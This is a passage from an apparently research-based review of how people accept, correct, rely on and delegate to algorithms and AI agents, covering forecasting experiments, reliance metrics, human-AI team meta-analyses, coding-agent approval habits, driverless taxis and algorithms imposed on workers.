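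Time pressure may also have favoured the delegate. The AI needed more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to review the adviser's offer or act on the coach's comments. Some changes may also have helped build trust, which the game did not reward. People tended to propose even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which can look fair. The trust this builds is useful to colleagues who will negotiate again, but these players were strangers who played only three games.

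### When the exchange is worthwhile

The forecasting experiments show that a right to correct an algorithm can lead many people to use one they would otherwise refuse. The free-change results, and more tentatively the bargaining game, show that people can lose part of the gain by using that right. Whether the right is worth granting depends on how many more people accept the algorithm and how much of the gain their changes lose.

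Suppose that 100 people forecast with an average error of 24 percentiles when they work alone, and that a model's average error is 18. These figures are close to those in the second-round table. If nobody can change the model's forecasts, 32 people use it, as in the first experiment, and the average error of the whole group is:

(32 × 18 + 68 × 24) ÷ 100 = 22.1

With a right to correct, 76 people use the model. Suppose that their changes make its forecasts worse by 1 percentile. The average error is then:

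(76 × 19 + 24 × 24) ÷ 100 = 20.2

The exchange is worthwhile, because the group gains more from the 44 people who join than it loses through everyone's changes. More generally, a right to correct reduces the average error when:

c < g × (1 − p ÷ q)

Here c is the accuracy that users lose through their changes, g is the algorithm's advantage over unaided people, p is the share who would use it unchanged, and q is the share who use it when they can correct it. In the example, the changes could lower accuracy by up to 3.5 percentiles before the group became worse off. If 70 people would have used the model unchanged, that limit would fall to about half a percentile. The right to correct the algorithm therefore helps most where people would otherwise refuse it, and its benefit nearly disappears when most would accept it unchanged.

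The formula also helps explain why the experiments' results seem to conflict. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the model, so g was zero and greater use could not make up for any harmful change. In the bargaining game, players used the adviser only slightly more than the delegate, which by this rule would justify losing at most 12% of the AI's advantage. They could switch the delegate off on any turn, so using it once committed them to very little. A right to correct matters more to people who cannot back out, such as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, who had to commit to 20 forecasts at once.

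An average can also combine gains for some people with losses for others. The 44 people who use the model only if they can adjust it reduce their error from 24 to 19, while the 32 who would have used it unchanged increase theirs from 18 to 19 if they make the same changes. Offering both versions avoids some of this loss. When Dietvorst and colleagues did so in the second round, between 10% and 32% of each group chose the unchanged model, and most of the others chose to adjust it. The formula leaves out the value people place on having a say, which is a reason to offer the right to adjust even when it reduces accuracy somewhat.

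As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues propose that AI agents announce each action and then take it unless the user objects within a set time. Users could veto an action without having to approve every step, but anyone who felt obliged to check each announcement would save little effort. The researchers did not test the idea.

### Other ways to reduce aversion

Some remedies, such as Reich and colleagues' reminder that algorithms can learn, don't change the algorithm's output, so they can't make it worse. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on such remedies. The remedies reduced aversion by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

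Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. That estimate is not for correction rights alone. Capogrosso and colleagues also mention, as promising examples, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. By a standard conversion, the rise from 47% to 70% in the 816-person experiment is an effect of about 0.53, and the rise from 32% to 76% in the first experiment is an effect of about 1.05. By that comparison, the right to correct is one of the stronger remedies, but the pooled average covers many tasks and the conversions cover one.

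A remedy that only makes an algorithm more attractive, such as telling people that thousands of others use it, may also persuade them to adopt a bad forecasting tool, and they would then have no way of correcting it.

### When the person knows something the algorithm does not

In most of these experiments, people had no more information than the algorithm, so their changes could improve its forecasts only by weighing the same facts better. Outside the laboratory, they often know more. The bike rental model used the weather, the time of day and the type of day, so a manager who knows that a festival will fill the city on Saturday has a good reason to overrule it.

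A tight limit on corrections would then do harm. If the model predicts 190 rentals for an hour when the festival will bring 600, a manager who can add only 50 to the forecast will still be 360 short. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* acknowledges that limits may not improve accuracy where forecasters have important information of their own.

Evidence from companies supports this. The earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites research by Fildes and colleagues on experts who adjusted algorithms' supply-chain forecasts. Their large adjustments reduced errors, but their small ones did not help. An expert probably makes a large change because she knows of something specific, such as a promotion or a lost customer, and a small one because a number looks slightly off. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of how people work with forecasting software,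 similarly reports that managers do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst.

The draft therefore suggests letting such experts overrule a limited number of forecasts by any amount. They could then adjust a forecast for a festival, but would have to leave most forecasts alone. In the airline task, the same rule led more people to choose the model but did not make the group more accurate. The rule suits people only when they have extra information rather than just a hunch.

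Even someone with better information has to notice that the algorithm is wrong, and seeing its output can make that harder. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. Likewise, a manager who sees a forecast of 190 may raise it only to 300 for the festival, when she would have said 600 if she had made her own estimate first.

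## Do people who accept an algorithm know when to rely on it?

Most people know only roughly when to rely on an algorithm. They hand more decisions to an AI when they believe it is accurate, but they are slow to adjust that belief to its actual performance. When they keep the final say over an AI that outperforms them, they usually do worse than the AI would have alone.

A person who delegates a whole task to an algorithm needs to know only whether it is better than she is on average, but taking its advice is harder because she also has to recognise which of its answers are wrong.

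### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an algorithm checks 100 payments for fraud and judges 75 of them correctly. A bank clerk sees each verdict and either follows or rejects it:

| | Clerk follows | Clerk rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Algorithm is wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Her underreliance rate, the share of correct verdicts she rejects, is 15 ÷ 75 = 20%. Her overreliance rate, the share of wrong verdicts she follows, is 10 ÷ 25 = 40%. The 40% is an upper limit because it includes any mistakes she could not have noticed.

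A payment is either fraudulent or not, so the clerk is right whenever she rejects a wrong verdict. She therefore gets 60 + 15 = 75 payments right, exactly as many as the algorithm. She caught 15 of its mistakes and added 15 of her own. She does better than the algorithm only if:

(1 − a) × (1 − o) > a × u

Here a is the algorithm's accuracy, o is her overreliance rate and u is her underreliance rate. If o stays at 40%, u has to be below 20%. If the algorithm were right 95% of the time, u would have to be below about 3%. A more accurate algorithm leaves fewer mistakes to catch, so a human check can more easily do harm.

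The clerk's score also doesn't reliably show whether she can tell good verdicts from bad ones. If she followed 70% of the verdicts at random, she would get 60 payments right on average, and if she followed 80% at random, she would get 65 right, even though she had learned nothing. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

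*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. The AI in its experiment was right 75% of the time, so participants could have matched that by always following it. Those who saw only its overall advice responded correctly in 61.8% of decisions, either by following good advice or by overriding bad advice. The figure rose to 66.9% when the researchers added explanations and separate advice for each type of data, but only because participants followed the AI more often. They were no better at recognising its mistakes.

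### Learning how accurate an AI is

People who see an AI's results can learn how accurate it is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how fast they learn in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The 240 American participants did ten rounds of each of three tasks: spotting grammar mistakes, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

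The participants in the paper's "controlled simulations" were real people who could earn a bonus of up to £3, and only the AI was simulated. The researchers wrote its answers in advance so that it was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief, based on how strongly the person held it and how likely the evidence was under each possibility. In this experiment, the rule amounts to:

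change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 100% if the AI was right and 0% if it was wrong. t is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest, and n is the strength of the starting belief, expressed as a number of imagined earlier answers. Suppose a participant starts out thinking the AI is right 60% of the time, and n is 9. If the AI's first answer is correct, she should raise her estimate by (100 − 60) ÷ (9 + 1) = 4 points, to 64%.

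Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but on average only 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, so she would move to about 62%. Adjusting too little matters more when the AI is bad. If it gets three of its ten grammar answers right, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate from 60% to 44%, but moving about half that far would leave her at about 52%, still thinking the AI was right more often than not.

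Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers estimated n. They asked participants in advance what they would believe after a correct answer and after a wrong one. Such guesses are imprecise, and random error in them would push the estimate below 1 even if people followed Bayes' rule. Other ways of handling doubtful guesses gave similar estimates, from 0.47 to 0.49, but none fully removes this problem.

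Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes but still overestimated its accuracy, so their loss of confidence is compatible with slow learning.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher, her first estimate in the next task was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as an error because they think a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, since a person may reasonably expect the same system to perform somewhat consistently across tasks. But carrying beliefs over misled participants here because the AI's accuracy differed so much between tasks.

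When deciding whether to delegate, participants relied on these beliefs and on their confidence in themselves. Biswas and colleagues estimate that someone equally likely to answer herself or let the AI answer would choose the AI about 55% of the time if she thought it 10 points more accurate, and about 46% of the time if she felt 10 points more confident in herself. They call belief in the AI the main influence, but the two effects are similar in size. We would expect this if people compare the AI's chances of being right with their own, which is a sensible way to decide as long as both estimates are about right.

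### Misjudging one's own ability

People who overrate their own ability may turn down a better AI even if they know exactly how good it is. In a study of 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own understanding. The paper also cites research by Ma and colleagues in which people with more realistic self-confidence relied on AI more sensibly and got better results with it.

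People can also be too confident in their ability to supervise. *SCAN* (2026), a guide to deciding which tasks to give to generative AI, cites work by Fernandes and colleagues showing that as people rely on such systems more, they become worse at detecting the AI's errors but no less confident. The guide attributes the decline to delegation itself. That is plausible, but people who are bad at spotting errors may also rely on AI more in the first place.

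*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants used AI on simple tasks more often than people had predicted, but found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. A person may have an overreliance rate of zero and still gain nothing from asking an AI if she could have worked out the answer just as quickly herself.

### Cadets and the public

Military officers may have only seconds to decide whether to believe an AI's identification of a target. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 West Point cadets who did a simplified version of this task in 2025 with 702 people from nine countries who did it in 2022. Everyone in the second group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

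Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or an enemy. They then received a second opinion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they had seen.

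When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. The paper also reports 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so they aren't overreliance rates.

The results for correct advice are harder to interpret. In both groups, refusals of correct advice made up about 45% of all the easier rounds with AI advice. This figure seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including people whose first answer was already right. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if these were all real rejections, people would have rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figure therefore can't be used as an underreliance rate, and the real rates may well differ between the groups.

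The researchers conclude that the cadets trusted the AI in better proportion to its reliability than the public did. However, the cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the public, whoever gave the advice, and this alone would make them follow bad advice less often. They also had better reason to trust themselves, because in practice they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, little better than guessing.

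One result does suggest that the cadets were more discerning. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Their training could explain this, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the surveys were three years apart, during which the public gained experience with AI.

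### Do people and AI do better together?

A person who knew exactly when to rely on an AI would do at least as well with it as the better of the two would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether people meet that standard. Differences were measured with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (+0.64), but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone (−0.23).

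The average hides two opposite results. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

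People had a lot to gain in each task from knowing when to rely on the AI. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People came close to this with the birds, where they corrected the AI's errors far more often than they introduced errors of their own. With the reviews, they rejected four more correct verdicts than wrong ones for every 100 the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at knowing when to trust it. That makes sense here, since people who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one will seldom notice when the AI gets it wrong.

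Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Their final decisions must correct more of the AI's errors than they reverse of its right answers, and must do the same for the answers the person would have given alone. Someone who never overrules the AI therefore cannot improve on it. In seven medical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which clinicians could become less likely to correct an algorithm that was much better than they were, which removed the chance of doing better together.

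Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older than today's chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). With one random score from the combination and one from the better of the two alone, the combination's score would be lower about 60% of the time.

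The −0.35 is less certain than the size of the analysis suggests. It depends on the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also measured only some of what matters. For example, a hospital may want a doctor to make the final decision so that somebody is responsible for it, even if that makes the diagnosis slightly less accurate.

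Participants' motivation may explain some of the loss. Crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, and Kaur and colleagues found that many experiments with crowd workers do not report paying them a bonus.

### Accuracy figures, confidence scores and explanations

The simplest remedy is to tell people how accurate the AI is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants got 49.8% right after seeing its answers, which was better than they had done without it. But if the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they could have come close to 76% by accepting every answer. People who know an AI's overall accuracy can tell that they should usually follow it, but not which of its answers are wrong.

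A confidence score for each answer can help people know when to rely on an AI, provided that the scores are higher when the AI is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the scores separated them, the more often the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing confidence scores, perhaps because it combined informative scores with uninformative ones.

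In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's confidence score was higher. A wrong answer with a high confidence score could therefore do more damage than one with no score.

Explanations have helped less. In the same experiment, they changed neither people's confidence nor how much people said they relied on the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations increased confidence in a chatbot's answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

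In the new analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, which seems to contradict this. But the analysis compared them with people working alone, and an explanation can improve on that just by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. The same persuasion would hurt their performance where the AI is usually wrong, as in the grammar task above. Explanations may be more useful when they show where the AI's reasoning differs from the person's, because the person then has something specific to check.

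People can also avoid judging every answer by deciding in advance who does what. A bank could let the algorithm handle routine card payments and send the clerk only the cases she can find out more about, for example by phoning the customer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether compared with people alone or with the better of person and algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

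## What do people hand to AI in daily life and at work?

People are most willing to hand an AI routine tasks, such as booking a trip, and least willing to hand it tasks that involve their feelings. People tend to give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience using them, even though half of American adults say they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It is much less clear whether users know how well the AI performs.

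### Nine areas of life

Wheeler and colleagues, in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each respondent rated one random scenario per area. The main question was how much of the task she would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task):

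| Area | Example of a task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Finding and booking flights | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Tracking a budget | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing a story | 1.93 |
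| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

In 41% of answers, respondents wanted the AI to do a lot or all of the task, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing. They were sharply divided on personal finance, where 17% wanted to hand over the entire task and 19% none of it, both among the highest shares for any area. Even in mental health, 10% wanted to hand over everything.

The question assumed the AI could do the whole task but didn't specify how well, so a respondent who wanted little help with her medication may have doubted the AI's competence or may not have wanted even a very good AI to handle it. The sample was also unusually friendly to AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it and more than half used chatbots at least daily, so Americans in general would probably hand over less to it.

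### Trust, fulfilment and privacy

Wheeler and colleagues use odds ratios to report what was associated with a greater wish for automation. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 40% chance means odds of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio is one person's odds divided by the odds of another person who differs in one respect but is alike in everything else the analysis covers.

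The odds ratio for trust was 3.03. Suppose one respondent has a 40% chance of wanting the AI to do at least a lot of a task. Another, who trusts the AI one point more on a five-point scale, has odds of 0.67 × 3.03 = 2.02, which is a chance of 67%. Her odds are three times as high, but her chance is less than twice as high. The last column below repeats this calculation for the other factors:

| Difference from the first respondent | Odds ratio | Chance, instead of 40% |
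|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI one point more | 3.03 | 67% |
| Wants the AI to lead one point more | 1.64 | 52% |
| Has used AI for the same task | 1.42 | 49% |
| Expects savings one point higher | 1.36 | 48% |
| Fears losing fulfilment one point more | 0.80 | 35% |

The first two results follow partly from the questions themselves, since someone who wants an AI to do an entire task is unlikely to say that she doesn't trust it to complete the task or that it shouldn't lead. The result for earlier use is also ambiguous, because using AI for a task may make people comfortable with it, but people who are keen to get rid of a task are also more likely to have tried AI on it.

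The table shows the effect of only one step on the fulfilment scale. If each step has the same effect, going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" that life would become less fulfilling lowers the chance from 40% to about 21%. Better results from AI do not remove this worry. A person who writes stories for pleasure gains little from an AI that writes better ones, and some people keep a task because they want to stay good at it.

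Concern about privacy made no reliable difference (the odds ratio was 0.95), although the level of concern varied widely between areas and was highest in mental health and finance. One reason may be that the analysis compared people with equal trust in the AI. If a respondent distrusts an AI because it might leak her bank details, the analysis attributes the effect of that worry to trust. The analysis also compared answers within the same area, which removes any effect privacy has by making people warier of AI in finance than in travel. Privacy concern therefore adds little once the other factors are accounted for, but it may still lead people to refuse an AI.

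Respondents who wanted any automation also described how the AI should work. Two-thirds of the usable answers were requests for help or suggestions, nearly half were requests for the AI to do the task itself, and a quarter were both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. Many of the answers they quote fit this conclusion, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. The others may have assumed they would have the final say, or may not have cared about it.

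### What workers want automated

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, put nearly the same question to 1,500 American workers about tasks in their own jobs. Of the 844 tasks, across 104 occupations, 46.1% had an average answer on the favourable side of the scale, even after workers had considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more out of 5, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. On average, at most about eight workers rated each task, so many tasks near the middle could easily have fallen on the other side.

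Workers rated how much they wanted each task automated, and in 69% of the ratings at or above the midpoint, they said automation would free their time for more valuable work. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. In the arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks had an average rating in favour of automation, and several workers wanted help with the tedious parts of a project but not the creative part.

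Workers' wishes had little to do with what experts thought AI could do. Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts to rate how well current systems could handle the same tasks, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with the workers' wishes. So experts thought AI could already do some of the tasks that workers wanted to keep.

Both groups also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on five levels from none to constant. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level they desire, and expect friction as AI improves. But they asked workers how much collaboration was needed "to complete this task effectively", so a worker could choose a high level without caring about control.

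Either side could be right about what the tasks need, since a travel agent knows which bookings tend to go wrong and an AI expert knows better what a system can handle. The experts also agreed only moderately among themselves, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both groups gave their ratings in early 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since then.

### How much freedom users give a coding agent

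The most detailed figures on how people use AI agents are about Claude Code, which writes and runs software. They come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and benefits when customers trust it.

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could switch this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

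Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people stop checking each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but new users can stop a bad action by refusing the agent's request for approval, while users who have switched off approval have to interrupt. So more interruptions don't show that experienced users supervise as much as before.

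The increase may also exaggerate how much individuals change. The data covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad experience with it would have dropped out long before reaching 750.

Users do keep some decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge who had made each important decision in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When the user knew the subject well, one instruction typically led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Experts probably give more precise instructions, which let the agent work longer before it needs another.

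The same division appears in what users refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate could be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, so many users had stopped reading requests altogether.

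In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval requests with an automated check as the default on most individual and team plans. Later figures will be weaker evidence of what users prefer, because many people keep the default.

### Half a million driverless rides

Driverless taxis are one of the few consumer products whose performance outsiders have compared with humans'. A passenger of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, picks the destination and leaves the driving to an algorithm. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries over 270 million miles.

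Waymo gave 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Crosses 500,000 Weekly Paid Rides Across 10 U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-written news page that cites TechCrunch. Part of that growth probably came from adding cars and cities, so it does not show that people became ten times as willing to ride. Regular customers may also account for many of the rides.

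Passengers cannot learn from experience that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo's figures imply about one crash with injuries per 1.5 million miles for its cars and one per 260,000 miles for human drivers. Someone who took two five-mile rides a day with human drivers would, on average, wait more than 70 years for such a crash. Passengers can learn from their own rides whether the car is comfortable, cheap and on time. Some may have read about the safety record, but we can't tell from the number of rides how many have, or how many would ride anyway.

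Even the published record doesn't quite answer her question, because it compares Waymo with human drivers in general, who, as the IIHS's president points out, can be impaired or drowsy. If she would otherwise take an ordinary taxi, she needs a comparison with taxi drivers.

She also gives up little control by choosing the driverless car, because she would not have driven the ordinary taxi either. The rides show that many people will accept an algorithm in place of another person, even when lives are at stake. Bigman and Gray's participants, by contrast, found a computer's life-and-death decisions in cars much less acceptable than a human driver's. But the rides do not show that people who like to drive would let an algorithm do it for them.

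### Why worried people use AI anyway

Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. These answers seem to conflict with how people use coding agents and driverless taxis.

Part of the explanation is that polls and usage data cover different people. Pew's survey of the general public included people who dislike AI, and they rarely become regular users of an AI agent. Even among users, willingness to hand over work varies from person to person. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how independently their coding agents worked in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their ratings,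 and differences between activities for only 2%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and differences in how each developer treats particular activities.

But some people who worry about agents also let them act with little oversight. In the same survey, 64% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, so at least about 28% of the sample must be in both groups.

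The 2% figure understates how much differences between tasks explain, because all 11 activities were part of software development. People distinguish much more sharply between tasks across daily life, as the gap between travel and mental health shows. A poll about AI in general covers everything from trip planning to AI that a company or an employer uses on people without asking them, and someone can enjoy the first and fear the second without contradiction. In Wheeler and colleagues' main analysis, respondents' general attitude towards AI did not reliably predict how much of a task they would hand over, after accounting for factors such as their trust in the AI for that task.

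People who want control can also delegate a great deal, because someone who can reverse a mistake has less reason to approve each step. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give their agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

Habit probably explains some of the careless approvals. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, at one point, replaced a permission request with one to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as we would expect if people stop reading after many harmless ones. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk.

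Convenience is the other likely reason. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Careful checking therefore uses up some of the effort the agent saves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that time pressure affects how closely software practitioners examine what an agent does, as do trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action.

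Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The odds ratio was 3.02, or 2.76 after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to have made developers less careful. Some respondents may tick more boxes and choose higher ratings throughout a survey, which would link the two answers even if awareness and approval were unrelated. Experienced developers may also hear of more incidents and know better which actions are safe to approve without close review.

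Differences between people and tasks seem enough to explain most of the conflict between what people say in polls and how they use AI. They cannot explain why the same developer worries about an agent's permissions and then grants them without looking. Habit and convenience can, but none of these studies varied the effort needed to check an action, so we cannot tell how much each contributes.

### What usage data leave out

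Usage data record only the tasks that people hand over, so Anthropic's figures omit the jobs that developers decide to do themselves. Such decisions are common. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The usage data also don't separate people who chose an agent from those whose employer told them to use it.

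Low use can be just as misleading about what people want. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot around the start of 2025. Those workers may not have known what AI could do for them, or the available tools may have been bad at their tasks. Some of the occupations may also employ few people.

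Above all, the data don't show whether users knew how well the system performed. Anthropic's staff may have had some idea. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People would step in less if they noticed the improvement, but these users know the product unusually well.

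Other users may misjudge even how AI affects their own work. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer to complete their tasks. The tools have improved since, but the developers were mistaken because they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and that is true however good the tools are.

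Anthropic cannot fill this gap from its records because it does not see whether anyone later used the code or discarded it. A taxi company with both human drivers and driverless cars could come closer by showing passengers the two crash records and offering either ride at the same fare and waiting time. The share who then chose the driverless car would measure how many people knowingly accept the safer algorithm.

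## How does choosing an algorithm differ from being put under one?

People who choose an algorithm can drop it when it stops serving them, while those put under one work towards somebody else's goal and may lose pay or their jobs if they refuse. In field studies, workers almost always followed some imposed algorithms and reluctantly followed others, and one imposed algorithm did worse than the managers it replaced. European law gives people some rights to an explanation and a human review, but little power to refuse the algorithm.

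### One route planner in two roles

Suppose that a private driver and a courier for a delivery firm use the same route planner:

| | Private driver | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | She does | The firm |
| Who chooses the algorithm? | She does | The firm |
| Who can leave? | She can switch it off on any trip | She has to disobey or find another job |
| Who sees how well it performs? | She sees her own trips | The firm sees every courier's trips |
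| Who bears its errors? | She arrives late | The firm may lose a customer, and she may lose pay |

Only the driver can change the goal. If the planner sends both women across a dangerous junction to save two minutes, the driver can decide the time isn't worth the risk and take another road. The courier runs the same risk, but her firm benefits from the time saved.

A delivery firm may know more about its route planner than its couriers do, because it can compare thousands of trips on the planner's routes with thousands on routes that couriers picked themselves. The firm may therefore be knowingly choosing a better algorithm, while a courier can only guess whether it is better unless the firm shares what it has learned.

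Who pays for an error depends on the contract. If a courier earns €15 an hour and a bad route wastes 20 minutes, the firm pays her €5 for the wasted time. If the firm pays her per delivery, she bears the loss, and the firm has less reason to fix the route planner.

The five answers do not always go together. A self-employed courier may choose her own planner but still work towards delivery times that a platform sets. An ambulance driver may have no say over the planner her service uses, but she and her employer want the same thing from it.

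### Do workers follow the instructions?

Workers can often ignore an algorithm that their employer has chosen. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2021) describes a field experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, Kawaguchi's algorithm recommended which drinks to stock in each machine and then learned from the sales. It raised revenue in simulations. According to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), it did not do so in the field because the workers, on average, did not follow it.

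The workers had an incentive to raise sales, but HKUST (2022) reports that they gave the extra work as their main reason for not complying. That would make many of their refusals sensible, since a worker who changes the drinks in a machine does all the work while the company keeps most of the extra revenue. But workload was probably not the only reason, because workers became slightly more willing to follow the algorithm when it took their own sales forecasts into account, which did not reduce their work.

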